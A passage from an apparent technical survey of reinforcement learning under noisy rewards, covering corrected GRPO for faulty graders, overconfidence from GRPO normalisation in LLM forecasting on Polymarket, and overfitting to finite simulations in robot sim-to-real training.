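For the grader with 20% false positives and 30% false negatives, an accepted answer now earns 1.6 and a rejected one −0.4. On average, a right answer earns $0.7 \times 1.6 - 0.3 \times 0.4 = 1$ and a wrong one earns $0.2 \times 1.6 - 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0$, which are the true rewards. The correction divides by $J$, so a poor grader makes the corrected rewards very large and erratic.

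The forward correction avoids the division and requires only the false-negative rate. It multiplies the update by $\rho_1$ for an accepted answer and by $\rho_1 - 1$ for a rejected one. In the example, these weights are +0.3 and −0.7, so right answers get an average weight of zero and wrong ones get −0.5. Penalizing only the wrong answers has the same average effect as rewarding the right ones.

GRPO's usual normalisation cancels both corrections. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so rewards of 1.6 and −0.4 give exactly the same result as 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore feed the corrected values directly into the update.

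Both formulas only rescale the noisy reward and shift it by a constant. When errors are independent, a plain policy gradient still points in the right direction on average, and the noise only shrinks it by a factor of $J$. Egashira and colleagues therefore describe the correction as effectively a change in the learning rate. The correction can still be useful, for example when a penalty for moving away from the original model would otherwise outweigh the weakened reward.

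In tests on maths problems, Cai and colleagues found that both corrections beat uncorrected training and came close to training on clean rewards. To estimate false negatives with a real checker, they had a small language model recheck a random share of the rejected answers. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) takes a similar approach and reports gains of up to 6.7 points on maths and 1.5 on code. Some of that gain may come from the training set-up. Gupta and Joshi point out that restoring a standard limit on the size of updates raised the uncorrected results by about 6 points.

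Zhu and Kang object that such corrections assume independent errors with known rates, whereas real labelling errors depend on the question. When they tried the forward correction with half of the labels wrong, it did no better than ordinary GRPO. Every method they tested scored more than 3 points below training on clean labels.

This failure isn't surprising, because the backward correction makes rewards correct only on average over all questions, while the model learns from each question separately and sees the same labels again in the next epoch. Suppose the false-negative rate is 50% because half of the labels are wrong, and false positives are rare. The correction then gives 2 for an accepted answer and about 0 for a rejected one. On a question with a wrong label, the right answer still gets nothing, and the wrong answer that matches the label gets twice as much as before. Cai and colleagues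 acknowledge that errors which depend on the content leave some bias. Their corrections still helped in tests with less regular noise, so this objection is strongest when the wrong labels are fixed.

### From faulty graders to real chance

All of these experiments study verifier error, which the researchers either added or, as with BIRD, found in the data. Every task has a right answer that the researchers know. When a trader loses money on a sensible bet, by contrast, the noise comes from chance rather than from a grading error, and nobody can look up what the reward should have been.

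We can extend $J$ to the simplest kind of outcome noise. Suppose the better of two bets wins 55% of the time and the worse one 45%. If choosing the better bet counts as the right answer, the TPR is 0.55, the FPR is 0.45 and $J$ is 0.1. A learner choosing at random should then improve about a tenth as fast as it would if the better bet always won. It still learns, provided that each bet has a new outcome.

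When a policy trains on a fixed record, the same luck acts more like the wrong labels in Zhu and Kang's experiment. Each past bet has one outcome, so in the 45% of cases where the worse bet would have done better, it does better again on every pass through the record. The tolerance for noise that Plesner and colleagues found doesn't apply here, because they redrew their flips. Zhu and Kang could correct their labels by checking the maths, but an accurate price history has no errors to correct.

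These studies also use rewards between 0 and 1, apart from small format penalties, whereas trading profits have no upper limit. The experiments don't cover tasks in which the best answer is a probability. If a model forecasts a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast and the weather record can both be correct.

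## Experiments on language models that predict random outcomes

Training a language model to forecast requires scoring its stated probabilities against random outcomes, so even a perfect forecaster often scores badly on a single event.

### Rewards that favour the true probability

A common choice is the log-likelihood reward, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to whatever happened. If the event's true probability is $p$ and the model predicts $q$, the average reward is

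$$p\ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

The slope of this expression, $p/q - (1-p)/(1-q)$, is zero only at $q = p$, so predicting the true probability earns the most on average. With $p = 0.7$, predicting 70% earns an average of −0.61, predicting 90% earns −0.76 and predicting 99% earns −1.39. Statisticians call a reward with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. Another is the negative of the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 or 0). Some plausible rewards lack this property. If the model earned $q$ when the event happened and $1-q$ when it didn't, predicting 100% would earn 0.70 on average and predicting 70% only 0.58.

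Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, points out that a forecast of one in six for rolling a six never gets the maximum reward. A forecast of 100% would have earned more after a six, and 0% would have earned more after any other number. The true probability earns the most reward only over many rolls. Training therefore relies on fresh noise averaging out, which requires the reward to enter the update unaltered.

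### GRPO and overconfident predictions

GRPO breaks that condition when it divides by the group's standard deviation. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) measured the consequences in two experiments with the log-likelihood reward. They compared standard GRPO with three methods that skip the division: a version of GRPO that only subtracts the average, PPO, and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which compares each answer's reward with the average of the other answers to the same prompt.

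The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories. The researchers drew each category's probability of a "yes" uniformly between 0 and 1, then drew a yes or no for each question using that probability. In place of a language model, they used a table of adjustable numbers to choose one of 99 predictions, from 1% to 99%, for each category.

In the second experiment, Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on the results of a laboratory study. Other scientists had reduced the activity of about 2,000 genes, one at a time, and measured how the cells responded. The model received the name of a gene and a list of 15 marker genes describing one kind of response, and it predicted the chance of a strong effect. Bereket and Leskovec tested it on genes that were not in the training data.

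The table gives three measures. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and observed frequencies after predictions are sorted into ten bins. Ranking is the chance that a random "yes" case received a higher prediction than a random "no" case. Accuracy is the share of predictions on the right side of 50%.

| Experiment and measure | GRPO | PPO | RLOO | GRPO, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
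| Artificial questions: calibration error | 0.239 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Artificial questions: ranking | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Artificial questions: accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Genes: calibration error | 0.292 | 0.038 | 0.040 | 0.036 |
| Genes: ranking | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Genes: accuracy | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

On the artificial questions, standard GRPO ended up predicting 99% for every category above 50% and 1% for every category below it. The true probabilities of the categories above 50% should average about 75%, so predicting 99% for them is off by 24 points on average, almost exactly the measured error. Accuracy didn't suffer because the predictions were still on the right side of 50%, and 75% is about the best accuracy any forecaster could achieve on these questions. GRPO's ranking score fell because it no longer distinguished a 55% category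 from a 95% one.

The gene comparison is slightly unfair to GRPO. Bereket and Leskovec tested every model after 15 passes through the data. The other three methods had their best validation rewards at that point, but GRPO's had begun to fall much earlier. They did this to see where GRPO would end up, but stopping earlier would probably have produced a less overconfident model. They also used equal numbers of strong and weak effects, whereas strong effects are rare in the original data, so even the well-calibrated models would need adjusting before a laboratory could use their probabilities.

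### Why the division causes overconfidence

GRPO draws a group of predictions for one question, and a single outcome determines all their rewards. The standard deviation therefore depends on which outcome occurred. Let $r(q,1)$ be the reward for predicting $q$ when the event happens and $r(q,0)$ the reward when it doesn't. Across the model's predictions, these rewards have averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$. For large groups, Bereket and Leskovec derive the approximate average advantage

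$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A(q)] \approx \frac{p\,\big(r(q,1)-\mu_1\big)}{\sigma_1+\epsilon} + \frac{(1-p)\,\big(r(q,0)-\mu_0\big)}{\sigma_0+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Without the denominators, this is the true advantage. If $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are equal, the division merely changes the step size.

The ranges of rewards for the two outcomes stop being equally wide once the predictions lean to one side. Suppose the model's predictions range from 85% to 95%. If the event happens, the rewards range from −0.16 to −0.05. If it doesn't, they range from −3.00 to −1.90, which is about ten times as wide. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two ranges equally wide, so the heavy penalty for the boldest predictions when they are wrong shrinks to the size of their small gain when they are right.

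A group of two predictions shows this most clearly. The true probability is 70%, and the model predicts 70% and 90%. The last two columns give the advantage of the 90% prediction.

| Outcome | Chance | Reward for 70% | Reward for 90% | Average subtracted | Also divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.7 | −0.357 | −0.105 | +0.126 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen | 0.3 | −1.204 | −2.303 | −0.549 | −1 |
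| Average | | −0.611 | −0.765 | −0.077 | +0.4 |

Subtracting the average reward correctly discourages the 90% prediction, but also dividing by the standard deviation encourages it. In a group of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference in rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) also notes. If the model next predicts 90% and 99%, the 99% prediction again gets +0.4.

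Something similar happens in larger groups when the predictions are close together. Over a narrow range, the reward is nearly a straight-line function of the prediction. If $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which a prediction exceeds the group's average, its advantage is about $+z$ when the event happens and $-z$ when it doesn't. On average that makes

$$p\,z-(1-p)\,z=(2p-1)\,z$$

For any $p$ above one half, training therefore favours predictions above the group's average, wherever that average is. Even for an event with a 51% probability, the prediction would slowly rise to 99%. Training works reasonably well at first because the predictions are widely spread, which makes $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ similar. In Bereket and Leskovec's simulations with a true probability of 70%, the bias was negligible when predictions were spread uniformly, clear once they clustered near 70%, and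 larger still after they had moved towards 100%.

Dropping the division fixes the problem. With the division, the average update points in the wrong direction, so training on more events only makes the learner follow that direction more steadily. Fresh outcomes don't help either. Reused noise is not the cause, since the other methods stayed well calibrated on new genes after the same 15 passes.

Bereket and Leskovec found the same bias in simulated updates with the Brier score, but they didn't train a model on it. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, did, and they extended the analysis to questions with several possible answers. If outcome $k$ has true probability $p_k$ and rewards have standard deviation $\sigma_k$ when it occurs, each update pushes the model towards

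$$\tilde p_k \propto \frac{p_k}{\sigma_k+\epsilon}$$

With three or more outcomes, this can sharpen the forecast, flatten it, or shift probability between answers. It sharpens the forecast if the more likely outcomes have smaller reward spreads.

Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, on 1,028 events from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on future events. They trained it with and without the division and tested it on 230 later events. Their Brier score adds up the errors for all the possible answers, so it runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. With the log reward, the model scored 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division seems to have made the forecasts worse. With the Brier reward, the scores were 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it, but about half of that gap comes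 from unusable answers. The run with the division produced 121 of these, and the run without it produced 3. Accuracy did not differ significantly within either pair of runs.

### Learning from a prediction market

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, found the same overconfidence on real events. They trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date before it closed, gave the model news headlines from before that date, and used the negative Brier score of its forecast as the reward. A second set of runs added 100,000 questions that a language model had written from sources such as news articles.

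The model saw each question once, in date order. Turtel and colleagues report that repeated passes led to severe overfitting, because the model had already learned what happened. The same problem occurs in the casino recording example, where the outcomes are die rolls instead of news events.

With standard GRPO, 39.3% of predictions were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% when the researchers removed the division. Extreme forecasts can be right, since many market questions have a near-certain answer, but many of these were exactly 0% or 100%. One gave a 0% chance that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference. Without the division, some answers drifted into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, so Turtel and colleagues added penalties for this. Their most accurate forecaster averaged seven predictions from a model trained with ReMax, which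 subtracts a baseline and doesn't divide.

The test set had 1,265 yes/no questions, and every forecast was dated after the last training question had been settled. Always answering 50% on these questions gives a Brier score of 0.25.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| GRPO without division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
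| ReMax, seven predictions | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about 40% of the gap between the untrained model and the market. Some of this improvement may have come from better use of the headlines, not only from better probabilities.

### How much of the betting profit was luck?

Turtel and colleagues also simulated betting. For every test question, they bought one share of whichever side was underpriced according to the model's forecast, at the last quoted price plus one cent for costs. The ReMax forecaster made $52 on bets costing $433, GRPO without the division made $54 on $428, and o1 made $39. An earlier abstract by the same group reported $127 for the trained model and $92 for o1. The profit came almost entirely from questions priced between 40 and 60 cents, where the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When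 prices strongly favored one side, betting against that side did no better than chance.

If the prices were fair and the outcomes independent, the total profit would have a standard deviation of about $14 from luck alone, and a profit of $52 would be hard to attribute to luck. But the questions are probably not independent. One of them asks whether London's highest temperature on a certain day will fall between 37 and 38°F, and a market can offer many such questions about the same day. In the extreme case where questions came in groups of ten that won or lost together, the standard deviation would be about $44. Turtel and colleagues treat each question as a separate observation and don't report how many distinct events the 1,265 questions cover.

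Every model made money, including the untrained one, so training can't explain all of the profit. Some of the simulated prices may not have been available to a real buyer, or some headlines may have revealed outcomes despite the researchers' checks. The $13 lead over o1 is even weaker evidence. If the two models took opposite sides on a quarter of the questions, luck alone would give the difference between their profits a standard deviation of about $14. Turtel and colleagues say that the simulation doesn't predict results in financial markets.

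Comparing forecasters by Brier score also takes many independent events. If the true probability is always 70%, a forecaster who says 60% scores only 0.01 worse on average than one who says 70%, while chance gives the difference a standard deviation of about 0.09 per question. It takes roughly 340 independent questions for the average difference to reach two standard errors. Telling 65% from 70% takes about 1,340, slightly more than the whole test set.

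In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search for its own evidence on more than 2,100 Polymarket questions. They report that it beat Claude Opus 4.5 on 265 questions, scoring 0.254 against 0.256 (lower is better). That difference is far too small to show that their model forecasts better. If they used the usual yes/no scale, both models also did slightly worse than always answering 50%, which would score 0.25.

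### Other ways of asking the question

Yes/no questions give a noisy reward because bad reasoning often reaches the right answer by chance. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, therefore turned about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. The model gives an answer and its estimated probability $q$ that the answer is right. It earns $1-(1-q)^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, plus a bonus for being right.

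Rewarding accuracy alone hurt calibration because the model's stated probability $q$ then has no effect on the reward. Using the Brier term alone discouraged the model from exploring on hard questions, probably because that term adds little reward for finding a somewhat better answer. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns at most $p^2$ on average from the Brier term, so finding an answer with a 10% chance instead of a 5% chance adds only 0.0075. The accuracy bonus adds 0.05 for the same improvement and gives the model no reason to misstate $q$.

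Chandak and colleagues report that their 8-billion-parameter model matched much larger ones on questions from May to August 2025. The questions needed careful cleaning because training made the model's forecasts worse when the researchers left in hints that revealed the answers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that nobody has tested whether the gains carry over to betting with real money or to tournaments against experts.

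*Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines in March 2026, describes how the forecasting group Mantic trained the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. Mantic used the Brier reward without the division and found the Brier score more stable than the log score, perhaps because a single surprise can't produce an enormous penalty. On a tournament scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, the model improved from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally ahead of the best general models. Always answering 18.8%, the share of "yes" outcomes in the previous tournament, would have earned 22.3, so a good part of the model's score, even before training, required no insight into particular events.

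Ye and colleagues got more training tasks from each event by asking for forecasts on several dates before it was settled, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 tasks. With one date per event, the model scored 0.668 on the test events, and with all the dates it scored 0.626. The extra tasks add no new outcomes, so they don't average out more luck, but the model can learn from them how informative the evidence is at different times. Ye and colleagues correctly account for this in their statistics by resampling whole events, which keeps forecasts that share an outcome together. Their best model still had a log score about 0.40 below the crowd's.

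The evidence on repeated passes over the training data is mixed. A recipe in Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL* makes two passes over 1,024 questions and gets most of its improvement from the first, a much milder effect than the overfitting Turtel and colleagues describe. The gene models kept improving for 15 passes. These studies differ in so many ways that the number of passes alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

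### Less luck in the reward

Levy tested how much random outcomes interfere with learning. He took school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75, treated each answer as a percentage, and replaced it with a single random draw at that probability. An answer of 40, for example, became 100 with a 40% chance and 0 otherwise. He then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the draws. In one run the model learned almost as well as with the true answers, but in another, with different draws, it did little better than a model rewarded only for the format of its answers. Two runs are too few to estimate how often each result occurs, but they show that how well a small model learns can depend heavily on chance when each outcome is drawn once and then fixed.

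For real events, Levy took the 512 Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume and replaced each outcome with the current market price. A price of 70 cents is a much less noisy label than a yes or no. His small models came closer to the market's probabilities than Claude Sonnet 3.5 did, but the comparison favors them because only they had trained to match market prices. This method teaches a model to copy the market, including its mistakes, so it can't show whether the model has any information that the market price doesn't reflect.

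*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) removes the outcome from the reward. During training on 680 questions, another language model graded each stretch of the forecaster's work against a rubric. The grader saw only that stretch and the beliefs carried into it. A lucky guess therefore gets no extra reward, but the grader's errors become a new source of false rewards.

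A more direct solution is to keep collecting new outcomes. *FutureWorld* (2026) generates about 2,000 questions a day about future events, stores the model's forecasts, and updates the model once the answers are known. The answers can't leak because they don't exist when the model makes its forecasts, and each day's outcomes bring fresh noise. However, each update has to wait until the events happen, and 2,000 questions drawn from the same day's news may depend on far fewer separate events.

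## Robotics: policies tuned to a finite set of simulations

Robots usually learn in simulators because practice on a real machine is slow, wears out parts and needs human supervision. A simulator can easily generate new experience, so in principle a policy never has to train on the same chance events twice, but many projects use a limited set of simulated robots. The policy can then work on those robots and fail on the real one, just as the casino agent's calls worked only on the recorded rolls.

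### Training on many slightly different robots

A simulator needs values for properties such as the robot's mass, the friction in its joints and the delay between a command and the movement. Nobody knows these values exactly, so domain randomisation trains the policy in many versions of the simulator, each with randomly drawn values. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, a review by Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), also lists body shapes, sensor noise, colours and lighting among the things researchers vary. Most projects draw the values at the start of an episode and keep them until it ends. Redrawing physical properties at every step can cause problems. For example, stacked cubes that kept changing size would separate or overlap.

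Let $\xi$ be one set of drawn values and $J(\theta, \xi)$ the expected return of a policy with parameters $\theta$ in that simulation. The trainer wants a high average over all possible draws, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\xi[J(\theta,\xi)]$, but can only compute the average over $n$ of them:

$$\hat J_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n J(\theta, \xi_i)$$

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define the simulation optimization bias as the average amount by which the best score on $n$ draws exceeds the best value that any policy can really achieve:

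$$b = \mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_\theta \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big] \;\ge\; 0$$

This is the familiar bias from picking the highest of several noisy scores. It can't be negative because the truly best policy is always among the candidates.

Their example is a catapult that has a 70% chance of being on Venus and is otherwise on Mars. The policy sets the spring's extension without knowing the planet, and the aim is to launch the load as low as possible. An extension of 0.5 m gives a height of zero on Mars, and 1.5 m gives a height of zero on Venus. An extension of about 1.25 m gives the lowest average height, 30 m. A trainer who sampled the planet only once would pick the ideal setting for that planet and expect a height of zero. The true average height would be about 40 m if the sampled planet was Venus and 118 m if it was Mars.

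With 30 draws, the bias falls to 0.91 m. Beyond the first few draws, the bias in this example is roughly proportional to $1/n$, so it is about 20 cm for 128 draws and 3 mm for 8,192. A neural network controlling a robot with dozens of uncertain properties has far more ways to fit its draws, so its bias may fall more slowly. But on average, more draws never increase the bias, because a single policy has to suit more simulations.

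### Deciding when to stop training

The bias can't be calculated directly for a real task, because that would require the best policy for infinitely many simulations. Muratore and colleagues instead estimate how much return a trained policy gives up compared with the best one. Their algorithm, SPOTA, works in rounds:

1. It draws a few simulations, five at first, and trains a candidate policy on them with PPO.
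2. It draws new simulations and trains a reference policy on them, starting from the candidate. It does this 20 times, with new draws each time.
3. It runs the candidate and each reference policy in the reference's own simulations, with the same starting positions and sensor noise. The reference's lead in return is one estimate of the gap.
4. It resamples these leads 1,000 times to find an upper limit on the average gap, with 95% confidence. If the limit is below a chosen threshold, training stops. Otherwise, a new round begins with more simulations.

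Each reference policy is compared with the candidate on the simulations the reference was trained on, so its lead should overstate the gap on average, which makes the estimate conservative. This assumes that training finds the best policy for each set of simulations. In practice, training can produce a mediocre policy, and a weak reference makes the candidate look better than it is. If the candidate beats a reference in some simulation, SPOTA looks for another reference that beats the candidate there, and counts the gap as zero if there is none.

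The check is expensive. In the first round, only a fifth of the simulated experience goes into training the candidate.

Muratore and colleagues tested SPOTA on two tabletop machines. One tilts a plate to bring a ball to its centre, and the other moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The thresholds were 50 and 60 points of return, a few per cent of the maximum, and the final limits fell below them, at 46.4 and 55.1. The researchers compared SPOTA with plain PPO, trained in one simulation with the manufacturer's values, and with EPOpt, which randomises the simulator but concentrates on the worst fifth of the simulated runs.

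In simulation, they changed one property at a time and ran each policy 360 times per setting. SPOTA and EPOpt kept working over a wider range of ball masses, friction and delays than plain PPO, although EPOpt performed somewhat worse under normal conditions. On the real machines, they ran each policy 40 times with the ball and 10 times with the pole. Plain PPO succeeded in only two of the ball runs and none of the pole runs, while the policies trained on randomised simulations mostly succeeded.

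This is good evidence for randomising the simulator but little evidence that the stopping rule helps. EPOpt, which has no stopping rule, also worked on the real machines, and the researchers didn't compare policies from earlier and later rounds of SPOTA on them. The confidence limit applies only to new simulations drawn from the same distribution. As Muratore and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can guarantee that the real robot resembles one of those simulations.

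### PEGASUS: reusing random numbers on purpose

Reusing chance events can help a learner if there are enough of them. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2000) proposed drawing all of a simulator's random numbers in advance and testing every policy on the same $m$ scenarios. Each scenario consists of a starting situation and a list of random numbers that determine every later chance event.

This makes comparisons fairer, because every policy faces the same gusts and slips. It also makes a policy's score depend only on its parameters, so the trainer can use standard optimisation methods that don't tolerate noise.

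The danger is a policy that suits only those scenarios, so Ng and Jordan worked out how many are enough. For a choice between two actions, they need

$$m = O\!\left(\mathrm{poly}\!\left(d,\ \frac{R_{\max}}{\epsilon},\ \log\frac{1}{\delta},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)\right)$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $d$ measures how flexible the policies are, as the largest number of situations in which they can produce every possible combination of actions. With this many scenarios, every policy's score is within $\epsilon$ of its true value with probability at least $1-\delta$. The top scorer is then at most $2\epsilon$ worse than the best policy, since its score may be $\epsilon$ too high and the best policy's $\epsilon$ too low. The number of scenarios needed doesn't depend on the number of situations in the task.

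The formula gives only a rate of growth, but for a finite set of policies, Hoeffding's inequality gives an actual number of scenarios. One of Ng and Jordan's tests was a small maze with 65,536 possible policies. With returns scaled between 0 and 1, about 3,000 scenarios would put every policy's score within 0.05 of its true value with 95% probability. That is only four times as many as a single policy would need. In the experiment, far fewer were enough to find good policies.

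Their second test was a simulated bicycle that had to reach a goal 1 km away. They trained on 30 scenarios and tested ten policies on 50 new rides each. The longest ride was about 1.07 km, whereas other researchers' earlier policies typically wandered for about 7 km. The policies had only 30 adjustable numbers, which probably explains why 30 scenarios were enough. We can conclude little from this result about a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers.

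Ng and Jordan also show how the guarantee can fail. Suppose there are infinitely many actions, each of which wins or loses 1 with equal probability, and the simulator uses a different rule for each action to turn a random number into a win or a loss. For any finite set of scenarios, some action wins every time, although its true value is zero. If the simulator used the same rule for all actions, they would win and lose together, so none would look better than another. How a programmer uses the random numbers can therefore affect how easily a policy overfits to them. When Ng and Jordan scrambled the random numbers in the maze, the policies got slightly worse.

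### Exploiting wrong physics

A policy can also do well in simulation because the simulator is wrong. Let $J_{\text{real}}(\theta)$ be the policy's expected return on the real robot. The difference between its training score and this return has two parts:

$$\hat J_n(\theta) - J_{\text{real}}(\theta) = \underbrace{\hat J_n(\theta) - J(\theta)}_{\text{luck of the draws}} + \underbrace{J(\theta) - J_{\text{real}}(\theta)}_{\text{wrong simulator}}$$

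Training on more simulations reduces only the error due to chance. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* gives the example of friction, which simulators often underestimate. A policy may learn motor commands that are too weak to move the real robot, and these would earn reward in every simulation with too little friction, however many were run. Randomising friction over a wider range helps if the range includes the true value, but it can't add an effect that the simulator leaves out. Muratore and colleagues suspected such an effect in their cart, whose plastic gear was badly worn.

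The paper on simulation optimization bias tends to conflate overfitting to a finite set of simulations with exploiting the simulator's errors. It describes the bias as the result of a policy exploiting modelling errors, but its formula doesn't include the real robot. The bias would still occur in a perfect simulator with uncertain settings, and it would disappear with unlimited draws even if the simulator were badly wrong.

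Testing the policy on newly drawn simulations can separate the two. If its return drops, it has overfitted to its training draws. If it does well on the new draws but fails on the robot, the simulator or the range of its settings is probably wrong. This second case looks more like the boat that circled for powerups than the memorised die rolls, because the simulator rewards the same mistake every time.

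One possible remedy is to train in several simulators with different faults. *PolySim* (2025) trained controllers for humanoid robots in several physics engines at once and tested them in MuJoCo, which was not used in training. The most varied combination, with three engines, did best overall. The paper argues that randomising the settings of one engine can't remove that engine's bias, which seems right. But testing in MuJoCo can't reveal errors that all four engines share.

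In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) study the case where neither problem occurs, because the real robot matches one of the simulations exactly and training finds the best policy for the whole set. The policy still loses some return because it doesn't know which simulation it is in. They prove that if the robot can always recover from a bad position, this loss grows much more slowly than the length of the task, so the loss per step approaches zero. The policy needs memory so that it can work out from its early movements what kind of robot it controls. The results are reassuring about domain randomisation, but their assumptions exclude most of what goes wrong in practice.

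### Thousands of simulations at once

Muratore and colleagues began with five simulations, and current projects often use thousands. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) describes PPO as the de facto method for transferring policies to real robots, and combines it with domain randomisation. PPO suits training in many simulations in parallel. *A General Peg-in-Hole Assembly Policy Based on Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used 8,192 simulations. It randomised the position and angle of the hole, however, so the large number of simulations is not evidence of how well the policy copes with different friction.

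*What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether the number of simulations matters. It compares policies for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, trained in either 128 or 8,192 randomised simulations. Both sets of policies did about equally well in simulation, but on the real robot, those trained in 128 simulations were less stable and earned significantly lower rewards.

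We would expect this result if the policy overfit to the draws, which suggests that even 128 draws can be too few for a walking robot. The evidence isn't conclusive, because running more simulations in parallel also changes the mix of experience in each update. With only two numbers compared, we also can't tell whether 8,192 draws are enough or whether 100,000 would be better. Based on this evidence, I think using thousands of draws has made this problem fairly small for walking robots, provided the draws vary the properties that matter.

 

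*GzDRL* (2026) compared training on randomised simulations with training on a single fixed simulation, the extreme case of a finite set. In both, a simulated drone learned to balance a pole. The randomised training changed the drone's mass, inertia and motor response by up to 10% every ten episodes. Over 1,000 test episodes with random settings, the policy trained with randomisation averaged 643 points and the policy trained on fixed settings averaged 440. Overfitting may not fully explain this gap, because the fixed-settings policy scored about as well in the test as it had during training (428).

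For robots that rely on cameras, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that varying the camera position and table height helped more than varying backgrounds, lighting or stray objects. Changing the background or camera position in every frame, instead of once per episode, raised success on real robots by roughly 3–8%. A background can change between frames without disturbing the physics, unlike the sizes of stacked cubes.

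Errors in the simulator's physics remain even with many simulations. As and colleagues trained policies for a robot arm, a small race car and the Go1, and all of them solved their tasks in simulation but did worse in reality. The arm found the cube but often failed to grasp it, mainly because the simulator misrepresented the contact between gripper and cube and the simulated camera images looked different from real ones. The car, whose tyre friction is hard to model, often overshot its parking spot.

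### Learning from a few real trials

Real trials can correct such errors, but they are scarce. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (Muratore, Eilers and colleagues, 2020) uses them only to adjust the simulator. The method trains a policy under one range of simulator settings, runs it a few times on the robot, and uses the average return to choose the next range. The experiments, which included swinging a ball into a cup, took 700 real runs in total across all the methods compared. The real returns are noisy, so a range can look good by luck. The method allows for this by fitting a statistical model to all the results so far instead of trusting the highest one.

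In more than 100 training runs, As and colleagues continued training the policy itself on the robot. They used Soft Actor-Critic, a method in which one network, the critic, estimates the value of each action and another, the actor, learns to choose actions with high estimates. The method stores past experience and reuses it in many updates, which reduces the number of trials needed on the robot but can amplify errors and overfitting.

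When the robot leaves the simulator, the critic's estimates no longer match the physics. The actor shifts towards actions whose value the critic overestimates. These lead to unfamiliar situations, where the estimates are even worse, and the policy can lose skills it learned in simulation. This resembles the overestimation in Q-learning, but here the errors come largely from the change in physics and not only from random rewards.

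The most important remedy was to let the critic catch up before changing the actor. If each critic update leaves a fraction $q$ of its error, then after $M$ updates the distortion in the actor's next step is at most proportional to

$$\beta_\pi\, q^M\, \|e\|$$

where $\beta_\pi$ is the actor's step size and $\|e\|$ is the size of the critic's initial error. If $q$ were 0.9, one update would leave 90% of the error and 20 updates about 12%. As and colleagues updated the actor once for every 20 critic updates and reduced its step size. All three robots then improved, whereas none did when the actor changed after every critic update. The robot arm reached an almost perfect success rate after about ten minutes of training.

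Collecting some real experience before the first update also made training more stable on the Go1 and the car, though the arm didn't need it. Keeping recordings from earlier training runs improved results on all three robots. More recordings reduce the influence of chance in any single trial, but they also train the critic on a wider range of real physics, and the experiments don't separate these effects. Each comparison used three random seeds, which were enough to show the large effect of slower actor updates but too few to measure smaller effects precisely.

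## Trading: agents trained and tested on one market history

An agent that learns to trade usually trains on a single record of past prices, and its designers can't produce more market history the way a robotics team can run more simulations. They then judge the agent with a backtest, which simulates how it would have traded over some part of that record.

The patterns a trading agent looks for are weak, and competition weakens them further because traders who find one exploit it until little profit remains. Detecting a weak pattern takes a long record. Researchers can extend the record with artificial price histories, but the model that generates them may leave out something important, much as a robot simulator can get friction wrong.

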